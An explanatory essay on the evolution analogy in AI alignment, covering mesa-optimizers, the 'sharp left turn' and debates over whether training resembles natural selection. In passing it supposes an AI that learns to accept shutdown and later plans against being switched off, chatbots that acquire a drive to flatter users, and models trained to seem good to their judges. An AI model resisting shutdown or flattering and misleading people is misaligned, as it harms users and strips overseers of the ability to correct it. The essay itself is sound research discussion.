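# The evolution analogy in AI alignment: human intelligence, inclusive genetic fitness and the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment

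## The argument from human evolution

The evolution analogy is an argument in AI safety that uses human evolution to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. For millions of years, natural selection favoured whichever of our ancestors left the most copies of their genes. This produced a species that has landed on the Moon, which selection never prepared it to do, and whose members routinely use contraception. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, expect something similar from machines. They think an AI trained to be capable and to share its developers' goals will remain capable in situations far from its training but will stop pursuing those goals.

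Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its developers intended. A property generalizes if it still holds in situations unlike those of training. Yudkowsky summarizes the human case by saying that capabilities generalize further than alignment.

### Selection, training and fitness

Natural selection has no foresight. Organisms vary, some variants leave more descendants, and the genes of those variants become more common. Gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network, also makes small improvements without foresight. A network contains billions of numbers, its weights, which start out random. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the network turns an input into an output, and an automatic procedure then adjusts every weight slightly, depending on whether that weight made the correct answer more or less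 likely. After billions of repetitions, the outputs are reliably intelligent. Engineers write neither the abilities nor any goals into the network by hand.

Natural selection and gradient descent are both outer optimizers, processes that select or train a system by its score on some criterion. Sometimes they produce an inner optimizer, a system that itself searches for ways to reach goals. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls the outer one the base optimizer and the inner one the mesa-optimizer. It uses a bottle cap as an example of something that was optimized but is not an optimizer. A designer searched for a shape that would keep water in the bottle, but the cap itself does no searching. Plants don't search either, and rely on responses that selection settled long ago. Humans make plans, so they do things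 that are entirely new from the standpoint of selection, such as building computers.

The criterion in the human case is a little more complicated than having many children. Inclusive genetic fitness measures how well an organism's genes spread, counting its own offspring and the extra offspring of relatives it helps, weighted by relatedness. The biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced it in 1964 to explain why animals make sacrifices for their kin. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours a gene for helping when

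rb > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper loses, b is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, and r is the relatedness between them. Suppose that help costs the helper one child and gives a full sibling three more. Full siblings have a relatedness of 0.5, so rb is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. That exceeds the cost of 1, and selection favours the help. For a half-sibling r is 0.25, the same act brings in only 0.75, and selection works against it.

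Yudkowsky (2007) explains in *Thou Art Godshatter* that relatedness is the chance that a relative carries the same variations within the population, not the raw share of DNA two animals have in common. By that raw measure, humans share about 95% of their genes with chimpanzees. He adds that no human had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century.

### How the analogy developed

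In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky explains why people do not care about fitness directly. An animal that did would eat because it had worked out that food leads to offspring, and it would have no use for contraception. Yudkowsky thinks such an animal is possible in principle, and he attributes its absence to the order in which brains evolved their abilities. For millions of years, brains could learn from rewards but could not plan far ahead. They could not work out that fat eaten in autumn leads to offspring the next summer, so selection built in many separate desires, including a liking for fat and sugar. Long-range planning evolved later, and animals used it to get what they already liked.

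In this early version, Yudkowsky puts much of the blame on evolution's own limitations. He says a human engineer who had just built a planner would have rewritten the whole creature around the one goal, but evolution cannot rewrite anything that fast. He allows that another billion years of selection might complete the rewrite. An optimist could reply that AI developers are human engineers, so they may not share evolution's limitations. Later versions of the argument have to answer this objection.

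Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, an encyclopedia-style entry that the LessWrong Wiki dates to about 2016, applied the idea to AI. It proposes that a system under enough optimization pressure may itself become an optimizer, or "daemon". Human brains at first pursued goals that tracked reproduction well. Then people began sharing ideas, their abilities rose very quickly, and their goals were no longer reliably linked to copying their DNA.

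Hubinger and colleagues dropped the word "daemon" because it was too suggestive of a person. They also gave reasons why training might favour a substitute goal, or proxy, over the real criterion. A proxy can take less computation to pursue. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, while a child who dislikes pain can skip the calculation. A proxy can also be shorter to specify. Nothing that early humans saw or heard revealed the existence of DNA, so a goal of spreading genes would have required an inborn model of heredity, whereas a goal such as food refers to things people can already perceive. Hubinger and colleagues called evolution an evocative analogy and "to some extent, an existence proof", but did not expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny.

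Three years later, *AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky 2022) listed reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, several of which rest on the human case. In point 15 of the version MIRI now hosts, Yudkowsky predicts that a fast gain in ability will break, at about the same time, many of the conditions on which alignment depended. Farming, which he places about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year human ascent, did not immediately make people's behavior diverge from inclusive genetic fitness. Contraception did, and it came late, in a burst of technology that was very fast compared with natural selection. In point 16, he argues that hard training on an exact criterion does not make that criterion the system's own goal. He says humans turned out this way, and that they are the only known case of an outer optimizer producing general intelligence. Points 21 and 22 give the theory behind the example.

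Later the same month, Soares (2022) named the predicted moment the "sharp left turn" in *A central AI alignment problem*. He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains its AI in video games and simulated worlds. The AI learns to pursue an objective stated in English, to let designated operators remove it from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy. Its abilities then extend to fields like physics and bioengineering, but its good behaviour does not. He compares this to human evolution. Apes ate out of hunger because they could not yet reason about fitness. Their human descendants could, but they kept eating for pleasure and invented condoms.

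Yudkowsky and Soares presented the argument to a general audience in September 2025 in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose fourth chapter is titled *You Don't Get What You Train For*. The essay *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* treats the evolution analogy as the book's main reason for thinking that training cannot produce aligned AI. The book puts new emphasis on how strange the resulting goals may be. Selection led people to seek energy-rich food by giving them a taste for sugar, but people later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and contains no energy. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares also respond to optimists who trust in human engineers. They argue that developers of modern AI are in the same position as natural selection, because they reward outward behaviour and take whatever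 inner machinery produces it, rather than designing a mind from first principles.

### The argument in premises

The versions differ in detail, but the following steps are common to the recent ones:

1. Natural selection optimized our ancestors for one simple criterion, inclusive genetic fitness.
2. This produced a general ability that reached far beyond the ancestral environment.
3. Humans do not pursue the criterion, even now that they understand it.
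4. Training an AI resembles natural selection in the respects that matter.
5. Therefore an AI's capabilities will generalize further than its alignment.

The first premise matters because a vague or changing criterion would easily explain why humans ended up with other goals. Yudkowsky argues that the criterion was exact and simple, and that humans still did not adopt it as their goal.

The usual illustration of the second is science. Human brains can do astrophysics, although they evolved under what *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* calls "literally zero selection pressure" to solve astrophysics problems.

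The most important words in the third premise are "even now that they understand it", because an ape that ignores fitness may simply not know about it. Modern biologists do understand fitness, and Soares observes that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate but show no eagerness to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations about reproduction. The claim that humans do not pursue fitness is disputed, and Soares defends it at length in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*.

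The fourth premise brings in AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that the resemblance is complete. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also from the book's supplement, they note that selection had to fit all its information about building a brain into a genome of about 750 megabytes, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network directly. They see a similarity in that both blindly alter inner parameters until the outward behaviour is right. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, denies that this similarity is enough.

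Even if all four premises are true, they describe a single case. That is enough to show that an outer optimizer *can* produce a capable mind with the wrong goal, which is the existence proof Hubinger and colleagues had in mind. Yudkowsky and Soares want the stronger conclusion that this will happen by default. In point 15, Yudkowsky replies to doubters that one relevant observation outweighs any number of observations of something else. That is fair, but the argument still needs a theory to show which features of the human case were essential and which were accidents of biology, because a single observation cannot show this.

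### Why nothing would correct the goal

The theory begins with a difference in feedback. False beliefs lead to failed predictions, and bad planning methods lead to failed plans. In training, these failures show up as errors, and gradient descent reduces them. They still show up after training for any system that can learn from its mistakes. In point 21 of the MIRI version, Yudkowsky says that reality "hits back". He also thinks that questions about the world have something close to a single set of right answers, so very different learners tend towards the same ones.

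This does not happen with goals. If a system's goal matches the training criterion in every case that comes up in training but differs from it elsewhere, no error ever appears.

Hubinger and colleagues express the point formally. Here, B is the training criterion, M is the system's own goal, θ is the network's weights and π is its behaviour. Training looks for the weights θ that maximize the average value of B(π), where π is whatever behaviour best serves M. M affects the score only through behaviour, so the criterion does not favour either of two goals that produce the same behaviour during training.

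Their toy example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door. All the doors in training are red, so the agent would earn the same reward whether its goal was to reach a door or to reach something red. If it is then put in a maze where the doors are blue and some other objects are red, it may head for the door or, with equal skill, for a red object. It can still navigate the maze in either case, but it is still aligned only if it heads for the door.

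More varied training data would help here, since a few blue doors would separate the two goals, but it would not always be enough. Hubinger and colleagues also describe a button that turns on a lamp after ten seconds, with a reward that depends on the lamp. An observer could tell from the delay that the reward comes from the lamp. But an agent that wants to press buttons and an agent that wants light both press the button as often as they can, so training based on their behavior can't distinguish them.

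*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a long review of the debate, reconstructs the argument for why ability would survive such large changes. Humans generated their own distribution shift, a change between the situations that shaped them and the ones they later met. They invented hormonal birth control, video games and ice cream, none of which existed on the savannah. They did this by coming up with ideas, keeping the good ones and building on them. That method works in any orderly universe, so it kept working in the world it had changed. But the changes also gave people many more ways to satisfy their tastes without having the offspring those tastes had once led to.

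In point 22, Yudkowsky adds that general intelligence has a fairly simple core, and that this is why it exists at all instead of a heap of unrelated tricks. He sees no such core for alignment, and in particular none that gradient descent would find more easily than natural selection could have found "want inclusive genetic fitness". Soares describes this simple-core asymmetry using an "attractor well", a state that systems tend towards from many starting points. Good thinking is such a well because many different kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately. He compares these shared lessons to the laws of arithmetic, which hold whatever one is counting. But the well leaves the system's goal as a free parameter. A system can learn to think well with almost any goal, and no second well draws the goal towards what the developers wanted.

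Soares goes further and argues that growth in an AI's capabilities will damage any alignment it already had. An AI that has learned to accept being switched off, but has no deeper reason to accept it, will at some point be able to work out that it cannot achieve much while it is off, and its planning will then conflict with its trained habit.

The feedback argument is more secure than the simple-core asymmetry. It is nearly a logical truth that training cannot distinguish between two goals that produce the same behaviour. This does not show that a system will learn the wrong goal, since the agent in the maze may have learned to seek doors after all. That conclusion needs a reason to think wrong goals are more likely, and Hubinger and colleagues argue that there are many more of them and that some are bound to be simpler than the right one. Yet their own account of the human case suggests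 that the odds can vary. Fitness was a hard goal for early humans to learn partly because nothing in their experience pointed to it, and the intended goal is easier to learn when a system's training data contain information about it. The claim that alignment has no simple core is therefore a conjecture about which goals are easy to learn in training, and the human example supports it only to the extent that human intentions are as hidden from an AI as genes were from our ancestors.

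### Two separate predictions

The sharp left turn adds a prediction about timing to the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment. The prediction is that at some point an AI's abilities will suddenly extend far beyond its training while its alignment does not. Soares does not think this requires the AI to rewrite its own code, and he notes that humans have outstripped the other animals without being able to redesign their brains. In a follow-up post, he lists the turn, the failure of alignment to generalize, and the breaking of existing alignment properties as separate items.

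Either prediction could be true without the other. Suppose that AI systems improve in small steps over many years, and that at each step they are competent at the new tasks but slightly wrong in what they pursue. Capabilities would then be generalizing further than alignment without a sudden leap. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* gives a possible present-day example in chatbots that flatter their users. Training often rewarded flattery, and the paper suggests that the models may have acquired something like a drive to flatter instead of a wish to help, with bad results for users at risk of psychosis. This required no jump in ability. Conversely, a system might become vastly more able within weeks and still pursue exactly what its developers intended.

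Human use of contraception and sucralose is evidence about whether goals carry over. As evidence that capabilities can rise suddenly, Soares cites the sharp increases in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity that humans achieved compared with all other animals. He mentions the reply that the invention of culture explains these increases, and that AI systems developed within an existing culture would get no comparable boost, but he declines to argue the point. Pope makes that reply central to his case against the sharp left turn.

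The difference matters to developers because, if abilities grow slowly, people can notice that a system has started to pursue the wrong thing and retrain it while it is still too weak to stop them. The catastrophe in Yudkowsky's point 15 also requires a sudden leap in abilities, with so many safeguards failing at once that nobody has time to repair them.

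## Whether humans abandoned genetic fitness

Most of the dispute over the human example concerns premise 3, that humans do not pursue fitness even now that they understand it. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares defends the premise with two imaginary offers. One would remove your enjoyment of art and beautiful scenery, which once led your ancestors to settle in safe places with plenty of food. A new module would instead find such places by calculation, with more foresight. If having no taste in art would make you less attractive to mates, an adjustment exactly cancels the loss. Soares would refuse, although a being that cared only about fitness would accept.

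His other offer is to kill you and use your atoms to build something that spreads your particular genes as effectively as those atoms can. A fitness maximizer would welcome this, but most people would find it abhorrent. Fear of death may partly explain their reaction. Soares says he would eagerly accept a similar bargain if the replacement pursued his own considered values, but partly because he expects it would bring him back. The offer about scenery is a clearer test because it doesn't involve dying.

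Soares uses these examples only for a weak claim, that humans do not literally optimize for fitness and regularly trade it against other things. He distinguishes this from a stronger and more controversial claim, that if an AI valued goodness only in the way that humans value fitness, the future would not be particularly good. He argues that two goals can agree closely in ordinary conditions and still have very different best outcomes, and that a powerful optimizer pursues the best outcome. The AI researcher Alex Turner replied under the post that the argument seems to prove too much. He imagined a copy of himself that also valued coffee at $40 a month, and doubted that the two would become dangerously misaligned once one of them gained power.

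The weak claim was familiar in evolutionary psychology long before anyone applied it to AI. Some biologists had described animals as if they were striving for fitness. Robin Dunbar, for example, suggested in 1988 that the varied social strategies within a species might all express one deep rule, such as maximizing the number of offspring reared to maturity. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, called it a seductive error to treat evolution's "goal" as the goal of organisms. Past selection built the mechanisms an animal has now, which produce fit behaviour only to the extent that the present resembles the past. On this view, people execute adaptations rather than maximize fitness. Someone who salts an egg is acting on an evolved liking for salt, whether or not more salt would help them reproduce.

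Shoshannah Tekofsky replied to Soares that there are exceptions. She knows people who make all their major decisions with the number and quality of their offspring in mind, and she says a small family can fit such a plan if the parents invest more in each child. Rob Bensinger of MIRI suggested checking how such parents react to the idea of raising many poor children with few options. This may often be the best strategy for fitness, since wealthier countries tend to have lower birth rates, so parents who really wanted to maximize fitness would at least be tempted by it. If they recoil from it, they care about their children's happiness for its own sake.

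### Whether selection had a target

Kaj Sotala, who writes on psychology and AI, also objects to premise 1. He argues that selection optimizes the trait itself, and that fitness measures how strongly selection favours that trait. He imagines a breeder selecting moths for a light colour. For simplicity, colour depends on one gene with a light and a dark variant, or allele, and each moth carries two copies of the gene. The breeder starts with 100 moths and lets those that look light enough breed. Each breeding moth contributes 100 sperm or eggs, each carrying one allele.

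| Alleles carried | Moths | Moths that breed | Light copies passed on | Dark copies passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two light | 36 | 36 (100%) | 3,600 | 0 |
| One of each | 48 | 36 (75%) | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Two dark | 16 | 8 (50%) | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 5,400 | 2,600 |

The light allele began with 2 × 36 + 48 = 120 copies and now has 5,400, so its fitness is 5,400 / 120 = 45. The dark allele went from 80 copies to 2,600, so its fitness is 32.5. The light allele's share rose from 60% to 67.5%. The breeder wanted light moths and never aimed at fitness. The fitness figures only measure how strongly that preference favoured one allele over the other.

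Sotala says the arithmetic is the same if birds do the selecting, and that in nature the favoured trait keeps changing. Dark peppered moths became common in England when factory soot blackened the cities, and light ones returned when the air cleared. In some bacteria, the favoured trait changes in a cycle. A strain that makes both a toxin and an antidote can kill its rivals, but once every survivor has the antidote, making the toxin wastes energy. Once the toxin is gone, making the antidote wastes energy too, and after the bacteria lose it, a new toxin-producing strain can invade. Sotala concludes that there was never a single thing for humans to be aligned or misaligned with.

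Leo Gao, an AI researcher, replied that the breeder, unlike the birds, picks a colour first and then arranges reproduction to produce it. In the wild, the surroundings determine which colour helps a moth survive and reproduce, and the population's colour follows. Survival and reproduction therefore explain both the shift to dark moths and the shift back, while a preference for one colour cannot explain both. Gao compares this to AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go by playing. Training might favour a tactic against weak opponents and drop it once opponents learn to defend against it, even though the reward is always for winning.

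Gao's explanation is better, but Sotala's objection still weakens the first premise. Yudkowsky describes fitness as an exact criterion, like a formula written down before training began, but it is closer to a summary that biologists worked out afterwards. The record supports the claim that selection consistently favoured whatever made genes more common in the next generation. This is enough for the analogy, but people can still disagree about what counts as success in conditions that had never arisen before.

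### Old drives in a new setting

Sotala objects to premise 3, arguing that humans still want what selection led them to want. A desire for sex was never enough to produce surviving children, because infants die without care. People also want to have children and to protect them, and both desires compete with everything else they value. He cites a 2022 poll in which 22% of respondents neither had children nor wanted them, which means the other 78% had children or wanted them.

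Sotala also denies that the conflict between children and other goals is new. Among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, 54 of the 141 births in one field study ended in infanticide. The Aché of Paraguay killed about a fifth of their children. Foragers generally have fewer children than farmers, who can put their children to work. Sotala borrows Robin Hanson's suggestion that wealth is returning modern people to foragers' habits. Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, adds that devices resembling condoms are at least 5,000 years old.

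This counts against Yudkowsky's account, in which the link between human desires and fitness held through the age of farming and broke in a late burst of technology, because people could limit their families long before that. But one of Sotala's critics pointed out that infanticide is a very poor substitute for contraception, since the mother has already gone through the dangers and physical strain of pregnancy. Anthropologists also found that foragers most readily accepted infanticide where parents had to carry small children on long journeys and could not manage more than one. Under those conditions, giving up one infant may save another, so limiting the family can serve fitness. Couples with plenty of food and a good hospital nearby do not face those conditions. Yudkowsky is therefore wrong if he means that people only recently became able to avoid raising children, but he may still be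 right that modern technology greatly increased how much fitness they lose by doing so.

Gao accepts that the drives are old, but says the analogy requires only that the same drives produce different results in a new environment. Sotala agrees with this version but rejects a stronger one, in which an AI trained towards some goal will by default end up so far from it that the goal is unrecognizable.

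Gao and Sotala still disagree about how far old drives can take people. Gao says that for almost all of history, nobody seriously tried to eradicate a disease. Then, in a very short time by evolutionary standards, people learned to mass-produce microscopic biological products, set up international bodies to coordinate the work, and eliminated smallpox. They did so out of curiosity, altruism and fear of death, all of which are ancient. Gao takes this to show how abruptly behaviour can change when people gain new means of acting on an abstract drive. Sotala replies that people in the distant past would have understood the project and might have cheered the doctors on. Both descriptions fit the example. Whether it is reassuring depends on whether an AI's drives would lead to things its developers recognize and approve of, which cannot be determined from the smallpox case.

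### Counting people or counting genes

Jacob Cannell thinks the outcome should be judged by the number of humans, not by what goes on in their minds. If a typical species of great ape scores 1, he says, humans score more than 10,000. He says failure would have meant a species becoming too intelligent to reproduce and dying out, and that archaeologists have found no ruined cities from an earlier intelligent species, such as dinosaurs. He considers it irrelevant that many people leave no children, since many individuals in other species don't either. He also doubts that a brain that reasoned explicitly about fitness would have worked as well as the one humans have.

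The commenter TekhneMakre replied that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to the alternatives in the same population, not large populations, and gave two genes as an example. Animals with gene A reproduce slightly more than their neighbours, but every copy of A makes all members of the species reproduce slightly less. Gene B does the reverse, so its carriers reproduce slightly less than their neighbours, but every copy makes all members of the species reproduce slightly more.

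In an invented example, a population has 100 animals, each of which would otherwise leave 1.5 surviving offspring. Carrying A adds 0.1 to an animal's total, and each carrier lowers every animal's total by 0.01. With 10 carriers, those with A leave 1.5 offspring and the rest leave 1.4, so A spreads. When all 100 carry it, each leaves 1.5 + 0.1 − 1.0 = 0.6, which is too few to replace the population. At every step before that, carriers leave 0.1 more offspring than non-carriers, so A keeps spreading even though it is driving the species towards extinction. B would have made the species more numerous, but it disappears.

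Sotala came across a milder real case while reading about biology. A bush that evolves a trunk can shade its neighbours and take their water. Once every plant has a trunk, they all shade one another and produce less fruit than the bushes did.

Cannell answered that selection also acts between groups, and that organisms have defences against genes that spread at their hosts' expense. TekhneMakre did not deny this, but argued that complex organs such as brains evolved almost entirely through competition within species. If so, the size of the human population is the wrong measure of success. It is also poor evidence of what people want. In a later dialogue with Cannell, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (TekhneMakre and Cannell, 2023), TekhneMakre notes that people developed technology for their own reasons and that it made them powerful. Their population grew as a result, as it might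 have for a species with quite different aims.

TekhneMakre also conceded in the dialogue that evolution has no goals and that it makes little sense to call humans misaligned with it, but still held that a process selected very hard for one thing and produced a creature that tries to do another. Cannell limited his claims about AI. He expects safety from large populations, in which individual failures average out, and says the comparison would no longer hold if a single AI suddenly took over. He likens that case to one medieval person conquering the world by magic. He puts the chance that such a world would still score reasonably well on fitness at between 50% and 90%, which he still considers a high risk of doom.

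Humans may also count as successful if the criterion is broader than genetic fitness. Katja Grace, in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, suggests that selection in its widest sense favours whatever tends to exist, including rocks and ideas. By this standard, humans could turn out to be extraordinarily successful, because they may eventually spread to other galaxies. But one commenter replied that survival and expansion help with almost any goal. A species could therefore achieve both without having been aligned with anything. Similarly, an AI's ability to continue existing would not reassure developers who had wanted it to do something else.

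*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) argues that Yudkowsky and Soares confuse genes as units of inheritance with genes as DNA molecules. If selection favoured the molecules, a cell could easily increase its fitness by storing extra copies of its genome, but cells generally don't do this. Selection favours inherited traits, regardless of what carries them. Most people want a future with many people like themselves in it, so the essay calls humans "somewhat" aligned.

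This correction weakens one of Soares's arguments. He had pointed out that parents would still love children who moved from DNA to silicon, but such children might also carry their parents' traits. His argument that people would refuse to die and be replaced by a machine that spread their DNA still holds, because they would be no more willing to die for a machine that spread their traits. TekhneMakre likewise reports revulsion at the thought of a humanity made up entirely of their own copies, which is about the best result that selection for relative frequency could have. The essay accepts the weakest conclusion of the evolution argument, that a selection process can produce something that does not aim to maximize the selection criterion.

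### Birth rates and unused opportunities

Population figures seem to offer a more objective test. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts global fertility at 2.25 live births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. More than half of all countries and areas are below 2.1, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century* (2024). In countries where few children die, 2.1 is the usual replacement level, the rate at which a generation replaces itself.

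The replacement level for the whole world is nearer 2.20, because child mortality is higher in poor countries. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick concluded in August 2026 that humanity had probably fallen below it, as IntelliNews reported in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026). The UN's baseline fertility rate for 2026 is slightly above replacement, at about 2.23, according to *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* (2026), and its central projection is that fertility will fall below replacement in two decades. The economists expect world population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, while the UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

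These numbers make it hard to believe that people in general are trying to have as many descendants as they can. Many of the countries with the lowest fertility are rich, and food and medicine there would let most couples raise far larger families. But the figures do not show that people have stopped wanting children, and a worldwide average does not show which genes are becoming more common. If every family halved in size, the relative frequencies of genes would stay the same. Where family sizes differ, larger families contribute more to the next generation. Tekofsky expects this to strengthen the desire for children over time, to the extent that people inherit it, although a few decades is too short to tell. The figures also do not refute Cannell, since 9 billion people would still far outnumber any other ape.

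Better evidence that people don't maximize fitness is that they ignore easy opportunities to have more children. TekhneMakre observed that sperm banks pay donors, whereas men who wanted to maximize fitness would pay the banks. Some serial donors have hundreds of children. Martin Randall found that the opportunity is more limited than it sounds, because banks accept between 1% and 10% of applicants and customers then pass over many of those. He still counted men's behavior as evidence against fitness maximization, and the low acceptance rate cannot explain why so few men apply.

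Premise 3 therefore holds in a modest form. Very few people make spreading their genes or traits their overriding goal, even when they understand what that would involve and could do much more of it with little sacrifice. The stronger claim, that humans have abandoned everything selection favoured in them, is false. Humans keep many of the drives that selection favoured, including some directed at children and kin, and these still lead people to have descendants.

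## Whether training an AI resembles evolving a brain

Premise 4 is that training a network resembles the evolution of humans. The human case is a warning to AI developers only if this premise is true. Quintin Pope thinks training should instead be compared with the learning that each brain does during its lifetime.

### Two levels of learning

In Pope's account, evolution acts on genomes, and a genome builds a brain with rules for learning and circuits that deliver rewards. Over a lifetime, the brain learns to predict what it will see and hear, and to repeat whatever brought a reward. Sweet food or relief from pain may bring a reward, but fitness itself never does, and no part of the brain measures it. Evolution also cannot correct a brain while it is learning the wrong thing. If a woman decides at twenty that she never wants children, selection can only leave her genes out of the next generation,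 long after she has formed her values.

Pope attributes the taste for ice cream to reward circuits that genes build and that respond to sugar and fat. When someone eats ice cream, these circuits fire and make that person more likely to seek it out. Evolution could not have selected against this habit in advance, because our ancestors had no ice cream. But a developer who notices an AI picking up a bad habit can stop rewarding it. Pope admits that this may be difficult, since developers often use trained reward functions whose exact shape nobody knows.

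The usual version of the analogy treats the ancestral environment as training and modern life as deployment, the period when a finished system is in use. Pope objects that no individual human learned in the ancestral environment and then moved to the modern one. A child born today starts with a fresh brain and learns from the modern world. Ancient and modern humans are therefore two training runs of much the same program on different data. A developer who trained two fresh copies of a program, one on English text and one on Japanese, would expect them to reply in different languages, and would not conclude that the English model had failed in a new environment. Pope thinks two separate training runs will usually differ more than one trained system does when its inputs change, so the human example makes AI look less predictable than it is.

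Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also studies the brain, matches the parts in the same way in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*:

| In humans | In AI |
|---|---|
| Evolution | At most, an automated search over a few settings of the training code |
| Genome | The training code |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training the network |
| An adult's thoughts and actions | The trained network |

On this matching, gradient descent belongs in the third row. It directly changes the network that people will later use, whereas evolution could influence human values only through the genome. Pope has compared evolution to someone trying to get a plane to a particular airport by choosing only the shape of its fuselage before take-off, without knowing where the airport is. Early humans also didn't know about fitness, whereas a language model learns a lot about human values from its training text. Pope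 claims only that human learning is a much better guide to AI than evolution is, not that it is an especially good one.

Pope's argument depends on how much of what people want comes from learning. Byrnes raised this point in reply to a question from CuriousApe11 in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023). He agrees with Pope that evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm, but notes that Steven Pinker, Cosmides and Tooby give learning a smaller role, and he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to their view. If genes determine much of adult motivation, evolution shaped human values more directly than Pope allows, and its failure to make people care about fitness is more telling.

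The comparison with human learning also has weaknesses. Buckman points out in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that people can pick up a skill from an explanation or a handful of examples, while broadly capable networks train on far more text than any person reads. Networks also have separate phases of training and use, unlike people. The amount of data does not affect Pope's point about goals, but the separate phases matter because a network with fixed weights can face a new environment after its training has ended. If Pope is right that this never happens to humans, we cannot infer from human history whether such a network will keep its goals.

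### Objections to Pope's account

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, asks why any of this should be comforting. If modern people are fresh training runs, what a learner comes to want depends on the details of its data, its training conditions and its abilities at the time. Developers change all of these with each new generation of models. This is a good reason not to assume that alignment will carry over from one generation to the next, but it doesn't show that alignment will fail by default, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares set out to prove.

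Pope also says that to repeat evolution's failure, a developer would have to deliberately create an obvious inner optimizer, train it on an objective that doesn't mention human values, give it vastly more computing power than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. Mowshowitz thinks these conditions are far too demanding, because an inner optimizer is equally dangerous whether or not anyone intended it or can easily see it. He suggests that a language model may already simulate optimizers inside itself to predict what goal-seeking people will write.

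Mowshowitz also says supervision doesn't have to be absent, only too weak. Survival and reproduction still provide some supervision of human culture, in that monastic movements whose members had no children stayed small. He thinks this check worked better when cultures changed slowly and has failed to keep modern culture in line with fitness.

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, may be an example of what Pope considers implausible. One reader of his essay asked whether such a chain might be an inner optimizer running for a long time on its own. A second reader replied that developers can train on the contents of the chain as well as on the final answer, whereas evolution cannot write an animal's experiences into its offspring's genes. The model also begins each chain with everything it has learned about human values, while a newborn starts again. The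 reply is convincing as long as people can read the chains, but the second reader expected training to push models away from readable language, which would remove much of this advantage.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the differences between gradient descent and natural selection make an AI less likely to end up with human-like values. Their example, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is friendship. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends. A small genome can't hold a complete guide to when betrayal is safe, so genes that made people actually care about their friends were a simple way to make them look like good ones. Gradient descent can fit a huge number of separate conversational patterns into a model, and is under less pressure to find the simple solution. They argue that a model can therefore predict what a loyal friend would write without becoming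 loyal, just as it can predict what a drunk person would say without getting drunk.

This is a plausible account of how a model could imitate kindness without having it, but it makes the evolution analogy harder to use. If gradient descent differs so much from natural selection that AI will not develop a human capacity for friendship, AI may not develop anything like humans' indifference to genetic fitness either. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that their main argument needs only the blind adjustment that the two processes share, but it is hard to know how much that predicts by itself.

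### Selective breeding

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, proposed animal breeding as a better comparison than natural selection because developers, like breeders, can deliberately shape what they produce. He imagined a programme that bred humans to be friendly and to accept correction, and thought they would quite likely have both traits across the range of present human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, he thought it might break down only at a level far beyond current human abilities.

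*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* develops the idea using the example of dogs. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands, lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Many modern breeds rarely attack people unprompted, and most of those that do come from lines bred for aggression. The essay does not treat dogs as proof that a superintelligence would be safe, since an extremely intelligent dog might replace its owner with something that loved it more and never tired of playing.

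The essay adds that a breeder can control rewards in a way that parents can't. A child's brain may make bullying or cheating feel good, and nobody can rewire it. A breeder can choose which behaviour to favour, as can an AI developer, but the developer doesn't have to wait for a useful mutation.

Breeders don't always get what they want. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, the pessimist recalls that selecting insects for small populations led them to eat larvae rather than breed less. Selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop produced bullies that made their neighbours lay fewer. The optimist replies that these results surprise only a breeder who hasn't thought about what the selection rewards. Evolution gave little feedback beyond which genes became more common, but developers can specify billions of desired outputs, which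 leaves far less room for strange solutions. The pessimist answers that all this feedback optimizes a model to *seem* good to the people who judge it.

A reader of Yudkowsky and Soares's book complained that neither its fourth chapter nor that chapter's supplement answers Christiano's breeding argument, even though Yudkowsky had called Christiano's post a solid contribution. A member of MIRI's staff then offered a response, noting that neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had reviewed it. The staff member gave the example of tigers, which are bright orange because their prey can't easily tell orange from green. Selection made tigers hard for their prey to see, but left their colour free to vary in ways the prey couldn't detect. Developers may likewise select for good behaviour in everything they measure while something they don't measure goes badly wrong. The staff member also mentioned pugs and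 bulldogs, whose breeders got the faces they wanted along with breathing problems.

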